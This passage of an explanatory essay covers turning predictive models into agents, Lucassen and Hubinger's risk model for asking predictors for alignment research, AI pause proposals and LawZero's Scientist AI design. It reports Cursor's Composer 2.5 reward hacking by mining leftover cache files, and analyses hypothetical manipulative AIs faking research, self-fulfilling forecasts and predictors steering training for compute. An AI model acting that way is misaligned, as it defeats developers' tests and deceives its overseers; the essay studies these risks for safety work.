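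RL can also replace some pretraining. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that newer post-training methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of newer post-training perform about as well as $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training. The factor depends on the test, and the example leaves out the cost of experiments. Still, a developer can use RL to make up for a weaker predictor, so the cost of the largest pretraining runs is not a reliable guide to who can build a strong agent.

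Besides money, frontier developers need many tasks with reliable scoring, and they need harder ones as the agent improves because the old ones become too easy. To make harder tasks, Cursor had an agent delete features from working programs, then rewarded Composer 2.5 for rebuilding them. The model sometimes used traces of the deleted code instead of rebuilding the feature from scratch. In one case it worked out the format of a leftover cache file and recovered a function's signature from it. Cursor found such cases with monitoring agents, which a small developer would also have to build or do without.

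### How many people can do it

Anybody who can pay for access to a model can write a scaffold for it. Retraining a model requires its weights, or a developer that sells training as a service. Many people have the weights of strong models. R1, for example, had 10.9 million downloads by September 2025. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) cites figures showing that users had made more variants of Alibaba's models than of Google's and Meta's combined. Most of these variants are probably not agents, but their number shows how common retraining has become.

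Some groups still can't train the largest models because they need too much memory. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has 1.6 trillion parameters at one byte each, so its weights alone fill twenty 80-gigabyte chips, and RL on the whole model needs several times as much memory. The weights of the smaller V4-Flash-Base, with 284 billion parameters, fit on four. A university group could rent enough chips to train the smaller model for a while. Most universities couldn't afford the tens of millions of dollars needed for something like Composer, but a well-funded start-up could.

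The best open-weight models also lag behind closed ones, by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, as Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026. So probably thousands of groups could make a capable agent, but only a handful could make one that matches the best. The high cost of frontier RL does little to stop the strongest predictors from being turned into the strongest agents, though, because labs that can afford to build those predictors can generally afford the RL too.

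### Gwern's argument

The price of turning a predictor into an agent limits who can do it. Gwern argued in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that developers would also have strong reasons to do it. The argument is partly about economics and partly about intelligence.

The economic part is that people want things done, and advice is only a step towards that. A driver, for example, wants directions only in order to arrive. Keeping a person in the process also limits its speed. Suppose an AI takes 10 minutes to draft a decision and a person takes 10 minutes to check it. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, the whole process takes 10.1 minutes instead of 20, and the person accounts for 99% of that time. The better the AI becomes, the more its owner gains by removing the person. Gwern's example is chess played by teams of humans and computers, in which people at first improved on the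 computer's choices, but from around 2007 their mistakes increasingly lost games.

Gwern also argues that agents should be better even at answering questions, because they can choose what to learn from and what to compute. Suppose a system must find a cutoff between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. If it learns from randomly chosen examples, it needs roughly a thousand. If it can choose each example, it can test the midpoint, discard half of the range and repeat, finding the cutoff in ten steps. Gwern extends this idea to choosing which parts of an input to examine, how long to think and when to use outside tools. He adds that an agent can always decline to act, so with enough training the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool. This argument is about performance, not about whether the agent is safe.

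The economic prediction has held up well. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, now works mostly on RL. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, attributes the labs' work on agents to user demand. Gwern allowed for an exception while agents were considerably worse than tools, and AutoGPT, which repeated itself endlessly, fits that exception fairly well. It is less clear that people will disappear from the process. A critic who works in high-frequency trading pointed out that trading programs are among the most autonomous AIs in use, yet their owners tightly restrict what they can do.

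The evidence on intelligence is more mixed. Choosing how much to compute has proved extremely valuable. On problems from a February 2026 mathematics tournament, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 31.7% when it answered without first reasoning at length and 95.2% at its highest reasoning effort. Ord found that RL gave a model only a modest boost when the length of reasoning was held fixed. A much larger gain came from reasoning about 30 times as long, which RL had made productive. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that there is little data on how RL scales and that RL has probably become more efficient since the first reasoning models. Cursor trains Composer with a reward that penalizes extra effort, and the penalty rises more slowly as a task gets longer, so the model learns to be quick on easy tasks and persistent on hard ones. Tools also raised V4-Pro's score on Humanity's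 Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, from 37.7% to 48.2%.

Choosing data has also mattered, though developers still make many of the choices. An RL model learns from its own attempts, but at Cursor the training program selects the tasks it attempts. RL improved both the average performance of Cursor's Composer 2 and its best result across several attempts, so it seems to have done more than make the model's usual solutions more reliable.

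But prediction is still the main source of knowledge. V4-Pro-Base, with 25 examples in its prompt, correctly answered 55.2% of the questions on a test of factual recall, and the finished model at its highest effort answered 57.9%. Cursor also gave three versions of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of extra next-word training on code, then the same RL. The versions that predicted code better earned more reward afterwards. One critic of Gwern's essay argued that intelligence would come mostly from prediction on fixed data, with agents as a specialised use of it. These results fit that view, and Gwern himself called RL "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch".

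Choosing how long to think is also very different from running a company unsupervised. A system that only answers questions could have most of the computational advantages that Gwern describes. Keeping such a system a pure predictor is difficult because developers usually teach these skills by rewarding results, and they can continue the same training with tasks that involve acting in the world.

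### Who still offers a base model?

In 2020, OpenAI's customers could use GPT-3 as a pure predictor. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not appear to offer public access to the base models behind their current products. In *Base Models vs Post-Training*, Andrew Mayne, who wrote prompts for OpenAI's early models, says he misses exploring base models. He says he could get them to do many more things than he could with the early instruction-following models.

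DeepSeek is the clearest exception among leading developers, because anybody can download V4-Pro-Base under a permissive licence. It is a strong model that DeepSeek has not trained with RL to act. But according to Kili Technology, a company that prepares training data, DeepSeek added records of tool use and multi-step work to V4's training before post-training began, so the model has already been trained to predict what agents do. The European Open Source AI Index lists smaller base models too, such as the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI and Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B-Base.

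## When does waiting for a safe predictor raise the risk of catastrophe?

A careful group that waits for a strong predictor risks someone else turning an equally strong one into a dangerous agent first. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (Lucassen and Hubinger, 2022) presents a simple model of this risk. In the model, running out of time is one of three ways to fail, and a group can often lower one risk by accepting more of another.

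### Trading one risk for another

Timeout risk, T, is the chance that somebody else's catastrophic AI comes first, and simulation risk, S, is the chance that the predictor answers as a manipulative AI would. Downside risk, D, is the chance that the group's own actions cause the catastrophe in some other way, for example because it builds an AGI with a method that doesn't work. If the three are independent, then

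$$P(\text{success}) = (1-T)(1-S)(1-D)$$

Suppose T is 60%, D is 30%, and the group doesn't use a predictor, so S is zero. Its chance of success is 28%. Now suppose it uses a predictor to save time, which lowers T to 30% but raises S to 30%. The chance of success rises to 34%, even though S rose by as much as T fell, because simulation risk makes no difference in the cases where the group would have run out of time anyway.

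For this reason Lucassen and Hubinger recommend moving risk from the larger of these to the smaller until they are about equal. In 2022 nobody was asking predictors for imaginary research programmes, so simulation risk was close to zero, and they thought the group could accept more of it to reduce the other risks. The group could lower timeout risk by asking for decades of uninterrupted research, or for many pieces of research in parallel. It could lower downside risk by asking for a solution that several named researchers had approved with high confidence. It could also make the opposite trade by removing text from the training data that makes a manipulative AI seem likely, which would lower simulation risk but make the predictor less capable.

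### Why an unlikely success is suspicious

Suppose the prompt consists of documents reporting that researchers have solved alignment. An accurate predictor has to infer how such documents would have come to exist. The researchers may really have succeeded, or an AI that already controls that world may have written the research and staged the reports. The AI might do this because it expects people in other worlds to prompt their predictors with such reports and use whatever the predictors write, which would give it influence in worlds where it doesn't exist.

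A predictor asked for a full solution to alignment dated next year has to compare the chance that humans wrote it with the chance that a hostile superintelligence did, though both seem far-fetched. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the players would almost certainly have been human, while in 2022 at least one would almost certainly have been a computer. The better the work someone asks for, and the better the AIs the predictor knows about, the more likely it is to predict an AI as the author. This is dangerous even if the predictor is only as capable as a human researcher, because advice written to imitate a hostile superintelligence would still be unsafe to follow.

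Let n be the predictor's prior probability that the world it is predicting contains no manipulative AI, and let c be the probability that the plan succeeds unaided in such a world. Lucassen and Hubinger assume that a manipulative AI would foresee the request and make sure that its world matched it, so the probability of an apparent success in its world is 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a reported success is genuine is

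$$P(\text{genuine} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{n \cdot c}{n \cdot c + (1-n)\cdot 1} = \frac{nc}{nc + 1 - n}$$

With n = 0.9 and c = 0.1, this is 0.09/0.19, or 47%. Out of 1,000 predicted worlds, 900 have no manipulative AI, and the plan succeeds in 90 of those. In the other 100, an AI fakes a success. The group therefore sees 190 successes, of which 90 are real.

If the group carried out the plan itself, it would succeed only 10% of the time. Asking the predictor is better whenever

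$$\frac{nc}{nc+1-n} > c \;\;\Longleftrightarrow\;\; n > nc + 1 - n \;\;\Longleftrightarrow\;\; n > \frac{1}{2-c}$$

If a plan is nearly hopeless, n has to be only slightly above 0.5. It has to be above 0.67 if the plan works half the time, and above 0.91 if the plan works 90% of the time. The table shows the chance that a reported success is genuine.

| | c = 50% | c = 10% | c = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
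| n = 0.99 | 98% | 91% | 50% |
| n = 0.9 | 82% | 47% | 8% |
| n = 0.7 | 54% | 19% | 2.3% |
| n = 0.5 | 33% | 9% | 1.0% |

The comparison assumes that a genuine success always gives the group a solution it can use, that reading a manipulative AI's text is always fatal, and that the real world contains no such AI yet. It also assumes that the group knows both numbers, but the answer it gets depends on the predictor's probabilities, not its own. If the group thinks its plan has a 10% chance and the predictor, which may understand politics better, assigns it 1%, the chance of a genuine answer is 8% instead of 47%, and the group couldn't detect the mistake from the answer.

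The same reasoning limits how much to ask for. Asking for an outcome with probability x multiplies the odds that the world contains a manipulative AI by 1/x. Lucassen and Hubinger conclude that nobody should ask for anything less likely than the prior odds of such an AI multiplied by the odds of success without asking. If n is 0.9, the prior odds are 1/9, so a group with an even chance of success without asking has a limit of 1/9, or about 11%. They think anyone even approaching this limit would need extraordinary confidence in their own forecasts.

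### Splitting a plan into steps

A group can carry out part of a plan and ask for the rest. Lucassen and Hubinger work out the options for a plan with two independent steps, one with a 90% chance of success and the other with a 10% chance. The table shows the values of their formulas for n = 0.9 and adds a plan in which both steps are hard.

| | One easy step (90%), one hard (10%) | Two hard steps (10% each) |
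|---|---|---|
| Ask for the whole solution | 45% | 8% |
| Ask for each step separately | 42% | 22% |
| Carry out the first step, ask for the second | 43% | 5% |
| Ask for the first step, carry out the second | 9% | 5% |
| Carry out both steps | 9% | 1% |

Two separate requests expose the group twice to the baseline probability the predictor assigns to a suspicious explanation, but each request is less improbable than the two combined. Separate requests are therefore better when every step is hard. They must be kept separate, though. Hubinger and colleagues point out that putting the result of one request into the prompt for the next makes matters worse, because a year's research appearing overnight is even less likely than the same research appearing after a year.

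Asking many times also gives a manipulative AI more chances. If each of ten answers has an independent 5% risk of not being genuine, the chance that all ten are genuine is about 60%. If the predictor's information shows whether its world contains such an AI, either all ten answers will be genuine or none will, and the chance stays at 95%. But if the AI hides well, that information would be inconclusive, and the chance would be closer to 60%.

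The formula leaves out one advantage of asking a predictor about a plan instead of carrying it out, which is that the predicted plan only has to produce a text. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking about a world where a nuclear war has set back civilisation but enough alignment researchers survive to keep working for a long time without any risk of a new AI. Nobody would want to carry out that plan, but the researchers' papers could still be useful in our world. But a group can't get an actual treaty or a well-trained research community from a prediction.

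Predicting a long history adds another danger, because somebody in the predicted world may build a manipulative AI before the research is finished. This is more likely over a thousand years than over ten, which is why Jermyn's prompt for a textbook from the year 4000 included a ban on advanced machine learning. Hubinger and colleagues see a deeper problem, which is that a good model will predict a misaligned AI if the real world is heading for one, so asking it about the future works mainly in cases where people were going to be safe anyway. The request therefore has to describe a world that is safer than ours but not too improbable.

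### Does the manipulative AI have to guess?

The formula makes the strong assumption that the manipulative AI knows exactly what the group will ask for. In a comment on the post, Jermyn objected that if the AI has to guess, and guesses right with probability p, the odds of manipulation are multiplied by p/x instead of 1/x. The group could force it to guess by choosing at random among ten equally good requests, so that p is at most 0.1. He thought it conceivable that any of a thousand weather patterns might push the politics of the predicted world in a useful direction, in which case the group could pick one at random.

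The reply was that a random choice gains nothing over a vaguer request. Suppose there are four helpful events, each with a probability of 1/4. They must be mutually exclusive, or the AI could make all of them happen. If the group picks one at random, the AI guesses right a quarter of the time, so p/x is 1 and the request raises no suspicion. But one of the four was bound to happen anyway, so the group gains nothing by asking. If each event instead has a probability of 1/8, p/x is 2. The group would get the same factor by asking for a world in which any one of the four happens, since the probability of that is 1/2.

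Jermyn found this clear, but the reply's author still wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on random choices, which might help in more complicated situations. The practical rule from this exchange is to ask for the least specific thing that would be good enough. The exchange doesn't show that a real manipulative AI would know the request. If it often guessed wrong, the danger would be smaller than the table suggests. For example, with n = 0.9, c = 0.1 and p = 0.5, 64% of reported successes would be genuine.

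### How much risk is a head start worth?

Lucassen and Hubinger illustrate timeout risk with a forecast in which the group's current plan solves alignment in 35 years on average and AGI arrives in 25, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. If both times are normally distributed and independent, the difference between them has a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1. Alignment comes first with probability

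$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{25-35}{7.07}\right) = \Phi(-1.41) \approx 8\%$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If a predictor saves the group five years, the chance rises to Φ(−0.71), or 24%. That is three times as high, so the help would be worth having even if it brought a new and independent 67% chance of failure, since 24% × 33% is about 8%.

Each further five years saved justifies less risk. Saving another five years would raise the chance of winning the race from 24% to 50%, which justifies accepting up to a 52% chance of failure. Saving five more would raise the chance of winning to 76%, which justifies accepting up to 34%. A group that is nearly certain to lose the race should therefore accept risks that would be reckless for a group level with its rivals.

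In this example the date of AGI doesn't depend on the predictor, but it does if people can convert the predictor into an agent. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the hazard (the rate at which somebody builds a catastrophic agent) is a constant 10% a year. The probability that nobody has built one after five years is e^−0.5, or 61%. If the predictor arrives then and offers the 47% chance worked out above, the overall chance of success is 0.61 × 47%, or 29%. Waiting is better than a plan with a 10% chance today, but worse than one with a 35% chance.

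The hazard should also rise once the awaited model exists, because other developers will have similar models and can turn them into agents within weeks. Suppose the hazard rises to 30% a year and the group needs two years to get the research, check it and put it to use. Most of the extra danger then comes in those two years, after the wait is over. The probability of reaching the end of them is e^−(0.5 + 0.6), or 33%, and the overall chance falls to 16%.

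More generally, let q(t) be the chance that the group's plan works if the group acts at time t, and h(t) the hazard at that time. The overall chance of success is

$$P(t) = q(t)\,e^{-\int_0^t h(u)\,du}, \qquad \frac{P'(t)}{P(t)} = \frac{q'(t)}{q(t)} - h(t)$$

Waiting therefore raises the risk of catastrophe whenever q's proportional growth rate is lower than the hazard rate. With a hazard of 10% a year, a group whose q is 30% today should wait a year only if it expects q to rise above 33%. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, mentions an earlier timing model with essentially this rule, in which it is best to act when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background hazard rate.

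### The shrinking window

Hubinger and colleagues expected strong predictors to shorten the time left before AGI in two ways. Researchers could use the same predictor to help them build more capable AI. They might not even need new research. The predictor could forecast the results of an action and whether a human would approve of them, and training a model to take the actions predicted to win approval could be enough to produce an AGI. So by the time a predictor can write a full solution to alignment, there would be very little time to use it, and the group that has the predictor would need a detailed plan well in advance.

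A careful group can limit the risks of its own prompts, but other people's prompts are a further problem. Training a strong predictor is expensive, but trying a new prompt costs almost nothing, so a rival that has copied the group's model can easily use it less carefully. Even if only one such model existed, a member of the team might ask it about stock prices in the year he plans to retire and read an answer that a manipulative AI would have written.

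The length of the window depends on how far ahead the group is. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) judged that the best Chinese models were about six months behind the best American ones, while a general index of capabilities put the gap at about four months. If a careful leader kept its predictor secret and its closest rivals were six months behind, it would have roughly that long, plus the few weeks that a basic conversion takes, to obtain the research, check it and then protect the world from less careful developers. It would also have to refrain from turning its own model into an agent, whereas all the leading labs have turned theirs into agents.

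### Using weaker models now

A group can avoid much of the wait by using the models it already has. Keeping to ordinary requests also keeps simulation risk low, because a simulation isn't needed to explain them. Hubinger and colleagues recommend asking only for work that the model can do, since asking for more makes an AI author more plausible without improving the answer. A group could try less and less likely requests and stop when the answers no longer improve. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest having the model imitate one researcher on a day when he is rested and in a good mood. People work much better on their best days than on their worst, so a long run of good days would be valuable.

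Whether using weaker models for alignment research helps depends on whether they also speed up work on AGI. In the 35-year example, if the models make alignment research one and a half times as fast, its average time falls to 23 years. If its standard deviation shrinks in proportion, the chance that alignment comes first rises from 8% to 61%. But if the models speed up work on AGI by the same factor, the chance stays at 8%.

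So far there is better evidence that AI is speeding up capabilities than that it is speeding up alignment research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. Alignment research would have to speed up by more than that to narrow the gap with capabilities. It might, because developers can choose to spend more of their models' time on it, but commercial competition pushes them to spend that time on capabilities.

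Early use also lets groups learn how to get research out of models while mistakes are still survivable, as Hubinger and colleagues point out. A group that waits would have to learn this with the most dangerous model, during the short window after it arrives.

### Pausing together

Waiting is dangerous because other developers carry on, so the hazard falls if they also stop. In the illustration above, cutting the annual hazard from 10% to 2% would raise the chance of getting through the five-year wait to 90%, and the overall chance of success from 29% to 43%. But a pause on stronger predictors would also delay the one the group is waiting for. It would help only if people and existing models made progress on alignment in the meantime, or if the agreement to pause let somebody build the predictor under supervision.

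Bostrom uses a more detailed model to ask when a pause should come. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can test it directly, and then to slow down. For many of the parameter values he tries, the best policy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. His calculations count only the interests of people alive today, who will die of other causes if the wait is long. Anyone who also gives weight to future generations should therefore accept longer delays. He also warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good.

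His advice puts the pause just after the strong model appears, which is also when converting it into an agent is most dangerous. He considers a world that becomes more dangerous at that point, and finds that doubling the death rate shortens the best pause only modestly. But that calculation is for a decision-maker who controls when the system is launched. If any of several developers can launch one, a single developer's pause doesn't postpone the launch, so they would have to pause together.

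Interest in a joint pause grew greatly in 2026. Lucassen and Hubinger had suggested inventing press statements in which everyone suddenly agreed that alignment was extremely important, as an example of an unlikely world to describe in a prompt. Similar statements now exist. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The statement says that these tools don't yet exist and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on a Saturday in September. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) describe obstacles to slowing down, including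 competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump.

More detailed proposals involve governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances while keeping current, safe applications available, so alignment researchers could presumably keep using today's models. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a story about the course of events it recommends, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

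A pause's scope matters as much as who joins it. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a base model predicts text. Developers would cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity is a good candidate for tracking progress. But it measures the predictor before it is turned into an agent. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that perplexity doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, and argues that limiting it would push labs to do more reinforcement learning.

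In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models built on base models of equal perplexity. He found that their scores on a general capabilities index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. He isn't sure the same holds for the leading labs, but if it does, a perfectly enforced cap on predictors would at most halve the speed of progress. Such a cap would fit the 2022 plan poorly, because it would hold back the predictor the plan needs while leaving developers free to make better agents from the predictors they already have.

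### What has changed since 2022

Lucassen and Hubinger's example assumed 25 years until AGI. This was only a toy forecast, but the plan did need a long period in which predictors could improve. In a November update, Lifland and colleagues expect an AI that could replace a company's whole staff of human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers choose to slow down. They put the chance of an AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. These estimates can shift within months. In August the group reported little change in its forecasts, and the member who expected the fastest progress gave the AI that could replace researchers only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group wrote the November update in a hurry and warns that it may contain errors.

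Short AGI timelines are still worth taking seriously. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that expert forecasters, AI researchers and he himself had all underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. If AGI is about two years away, alignment has an even chance of coming first only if it also takes about two years, so cutting five years from a 35-year plan would not help.

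The assumption that n is high has also become doubtful. Lucassen and Hubinger thought that asking probably beat acting in 2022, but warned that this could change if developers had to include newer text in the training data and n fell below 0.5. At n = 0.5 and c = 0.1, a reported success is genuine 9% of the time, so asking does slightly worse than simply carrying out the plan. Nobody has measured n for a current model. Recent training data contain a lot of text by AIs and many reports of AI agents that deceived people or broke into computer systems, and a good predictor should take these into account. They fall well short of evidence that an AI secretly controls events, so n may have fallen only a little. A developer could train on older text to reduce this risk, but its predictor would then lack recent information that other developers' predictors have.

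The formula also assumes that the model is a predictor. In 2022 it was reasonable to expect that the strongest available models would be predictors for some time, and that a careful group could have sole access to one. The strongest models of 2026 have all been through large amounts of RL, and even base models have often been trained on records of agents at work. If RL has given a model goals of its own, how dangerous its answer is no longer depends mainly on how unlikely the request was. Asking for less, which reduces simulation risk, would then protect much less.

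## Can a predictor be trained so that it has no goals of its own?

A group could train a new kind of predictor from scratch and never reward it for the effects of its answers, instead of relying on models that have already been through RL. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is trying to do this with Scientist AI, the non-agentic system that Bengio and others proposed in 2025. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design and proves an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound depends on two numbers that nobody has measured, and LawZero has not yet reported results from a working prototype.

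### From text to probabilities

Bengio and colleagues trace unwanted goals to two sources. A model trained to imitate people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and RL from human feedback rewards answers for their effect on the person rating them. Scientist AI is an attempt to avoid both, and it works in three stages.

The first stage, contextualisation, rewrites the training text so that every record is true. It records direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven theorems as facts, and almost everything else as a claim that somebody made, with its source and date. For example, "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" becomes a record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated this in 2025, which is true whether or not the Earth is accelerating. If people flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary base model would become more likely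 to repeat them. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, expect that a model trained on the rewritten text would only learn more about the people who make such claims.

In the second stage, a neural network learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user enters "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the predictor answers 0.05. The target of training is the Bayesian posterior

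$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

where y is the statement, x is the context, D_n is a fixed collection of n records, and P₀ is a broad prior, for example one that favours explanations with short descriptions. The training objective J is zero only if the network's answer Q(y|x) equals P_n(y|x) for every question.

Most of the records only show who claimed what, so the network also has to infer which claims were true. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes reasons for each record. For a record that somebody claimed X, one of these reasons must be "X is true". A single fact can explain what thousands of unconnected people wrote, so Bengio and colleagues expect factual explanations to do better than a separate explanation for each writer. A user could then ask whether a compound is toxic, instead of what a chemist would say about it. For hard questions, the Explainer can propose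 intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the system averages the network's answers over several sets of these statements.

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend on the prior, the data and the network, but not on the effects those answers will have. An honest predictor can still be wrong, because the data may be incomplete and the network only approximates the posterior.

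In the third stage, a scaffold decides whether to release an answer. The designers first specify a harmful event H. Before releasing an answer q, the scaffold asks the predictor how likely H is with and without the release, and computes

$$\Delta = \max\big(0,\; \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release } q) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release nothing})\big)$$

where logit p is log(p/(1−p)), the logarithm of the odds. If Δ reaches a threshold α, the scaffold withholds the answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, Δ would be about 3.7, meaning that the release makes the odds of harm 42 times as high, and the scaffold would withhold the answer. The threshold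 needs care, because a rise in the chance of harm from 1% to 2% gives a Δ of 0.70, while a rise from 50% to 60% gives only 0.41.

### Consequence-invariant training

Training is consequence-invariant if nothing in it selects a predictor for the effects of its released answers. This applies to the objective, to the rule that updates the weights and to the rule for choosing among checkpoints, the versions of the network that developers save along the way. It forbids several common practices:

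- **RL on outcomes.** Developers may not reward answers for what they bring about, including a user's approval.
- **Choosing checkpoints by results after release.** Suppose a developer releases ten versions and keeps the one whose market forecasts come true most often. A version whose forecasts frighten investors into fulfilling them has an advantage, so the developer is selecting for influence without intending to.
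- **Training on anticipated results.** Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, warns that a model trained to reduce its future errors might bias its predictions so that engineers give it more computing power.

The rule allows developers to train the predictor to forecast the consequences of its answers, which the guardrail requires. Developers may also record what happened after a release and add it to the data for a later training run. A critic of the 2025 proposal worried that a predictor could use this to send messages to itself, by affecting the world in ways that later appear in its training data. Nothing within a single run would reward such messages. But a company that drops a design because customers disliked its answers is selecting designs for the consequences of their answers. Bengio and colleagues exclude this too, though a commercial developer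 would find that hard to obey.

They also give a mathematical definition, based on relabelling the future. One example is to swap heads and tails for every future coin flip. Let σ be any relabelling that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, and let σQ be the predictor Q after the relabelling. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

$$\Pr(Q \to Q') = \Pr(\sigma Q \to \sigma Q')$$

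where Pr(Q → Q′) is the probability that one training step turns the predictor Q into the predictor Q′. Training that favoured predictors for making a coin land heads would fail, because it would treat them differently once heads and tails were swapped. The exact posterior has the same symmetry. Since σ changes neither the data nor the prior probabilities,

$$P_n(\sigma y \mid \sigma x) = \frac{P_0(\sigma y, \sigma x, D_n)}{P_0(\sigma x, D_n)} = \frac{P_0(y, x, D_n)}{P_0(x, D_n)} = P_n(y \mid x)$$

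Bengio and colleagues illustrate what this rules out with a counter that moves up or down by one at each step. If the predictor publishes a probability between 25% and 75% for an upward move, that becomes the actual probability. A predictor with this symmetry that forecasts 60% when the counter is at +3 must forecast 40% at −3. It therefore can't steer the counter towards +5 from both points, because that would take forecasts above 50% at each. But it could steer the counter towards 0, because the symmetry allows a forecast below 50% at +3 and above 50% at −3. How well a real predictor would be protected against a particular harm depends on how many such symmetries involve that harm, and Bengio and colleagues do not analyse this.

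### Self-fulfilling predictions

The counter is a simple case of a self-fulfilling prediction. In LawZero's example, a footballer who plays for Brazil can make an accurate World Cup forecast by predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game.

A published forecast can have a similar effect by changing what its readers do. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 50%, and a 90% chance otherwise, because depositors rush to withdraw their money. A forecast of either 5% or 90% would then be accurate. Rewarding a predictor for how accurate its forecasts are once published would favour whichever outcome is easier to predict, whether or not it is good for anybody.

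Scientist AI separates predicting from choosing. Training teaches the predictor to answer questions such as "If you published q, how likely would the bank be to fail?" It treats publication as an outside intervention, written do(Q̃ = q), and no training signal comes back from the result. When somebody uses the system, the scaffold looks for a value that remains correct after publication:

$$q = Q(\text{failure} \mid \operatorname{do}(\tilde Q = q))$$

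In the bank example, the scaffold finds two correct values, 5% and 90%, and has to choose between them by an explicit rule that people can audit. One acceptable rule is to choose the value with the lower predicted harm, here 5%. Sometimes no value would be correct once published. For example, drivers might avoid a road whenever the published chance of a traffic jam is 50% or more, which cuts the real chance to 10%, while any forecast below 50% leaves it at 80%. The scaffold can then publish the value with the smallest error, just under 50%.

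A scaffold that publishes the 5% forecast to save the bank is acting as an agent in a small way, because it chooses its output for the effect it will have. Bengio and colleagues accept this because the goal is written in code that people can inspect. Fornasiere and colleagues had suggested choosing without regard to consequences, for example by picking the forecast that commits to the least about the future. The bank's depositors would probably prefer the rule that saves the bank, but that rule gives whoever writes it some power over events.

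Another objection to the 2025 proposal was that people are supposed to act on the predictor's forecasts, so a predictor that ignores its own effects will be less accurate. That is true, and the 2026 design avoids the problem by modelling those effects. But the training data contain little or no evidence of how people react to this particular predictor, and Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating such hypothetical questions accurately an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest staging small situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data.

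### The safety bound

Even if the exact posterior is harmless, training only approaches it, and one of the imperfect predictors along the way might be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit the designers set. They measure this increase under the posterior P_n, comparing the whole period of use with a policy of never answering.

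They then sort predictors into bands with similar values of the training loss J. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's weights are still random. Let C be the most that training can multiply that share within a band. If ν_t is the probability of getting a given kind of predictor after t steps of training, then

$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous}) = \sum_B \nu_t(\text{dangerous} \mid B)\,\nu_t(B) \;\le\; \sum_B C R\,\nu_t(B) = C R$$

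The sum runs over the bands B. The inequality holds because the dangerous share in each band is at most C times its starting value, which is at most R. The last step holds because the probabilities of the bands add up to one.

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C is instead a billion, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out. How reassuring the theorem is therefore depends on how strong the arguments are that R and C are small.

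The argument about R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Suppose the predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm to 100 users would require it to wrongly approve 100 messages to each. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. Bengio makes the same point with Go, where if one move in a hundred is good, a player who moves at random has a 10^−200 chance of finding 100 good moves in a row.

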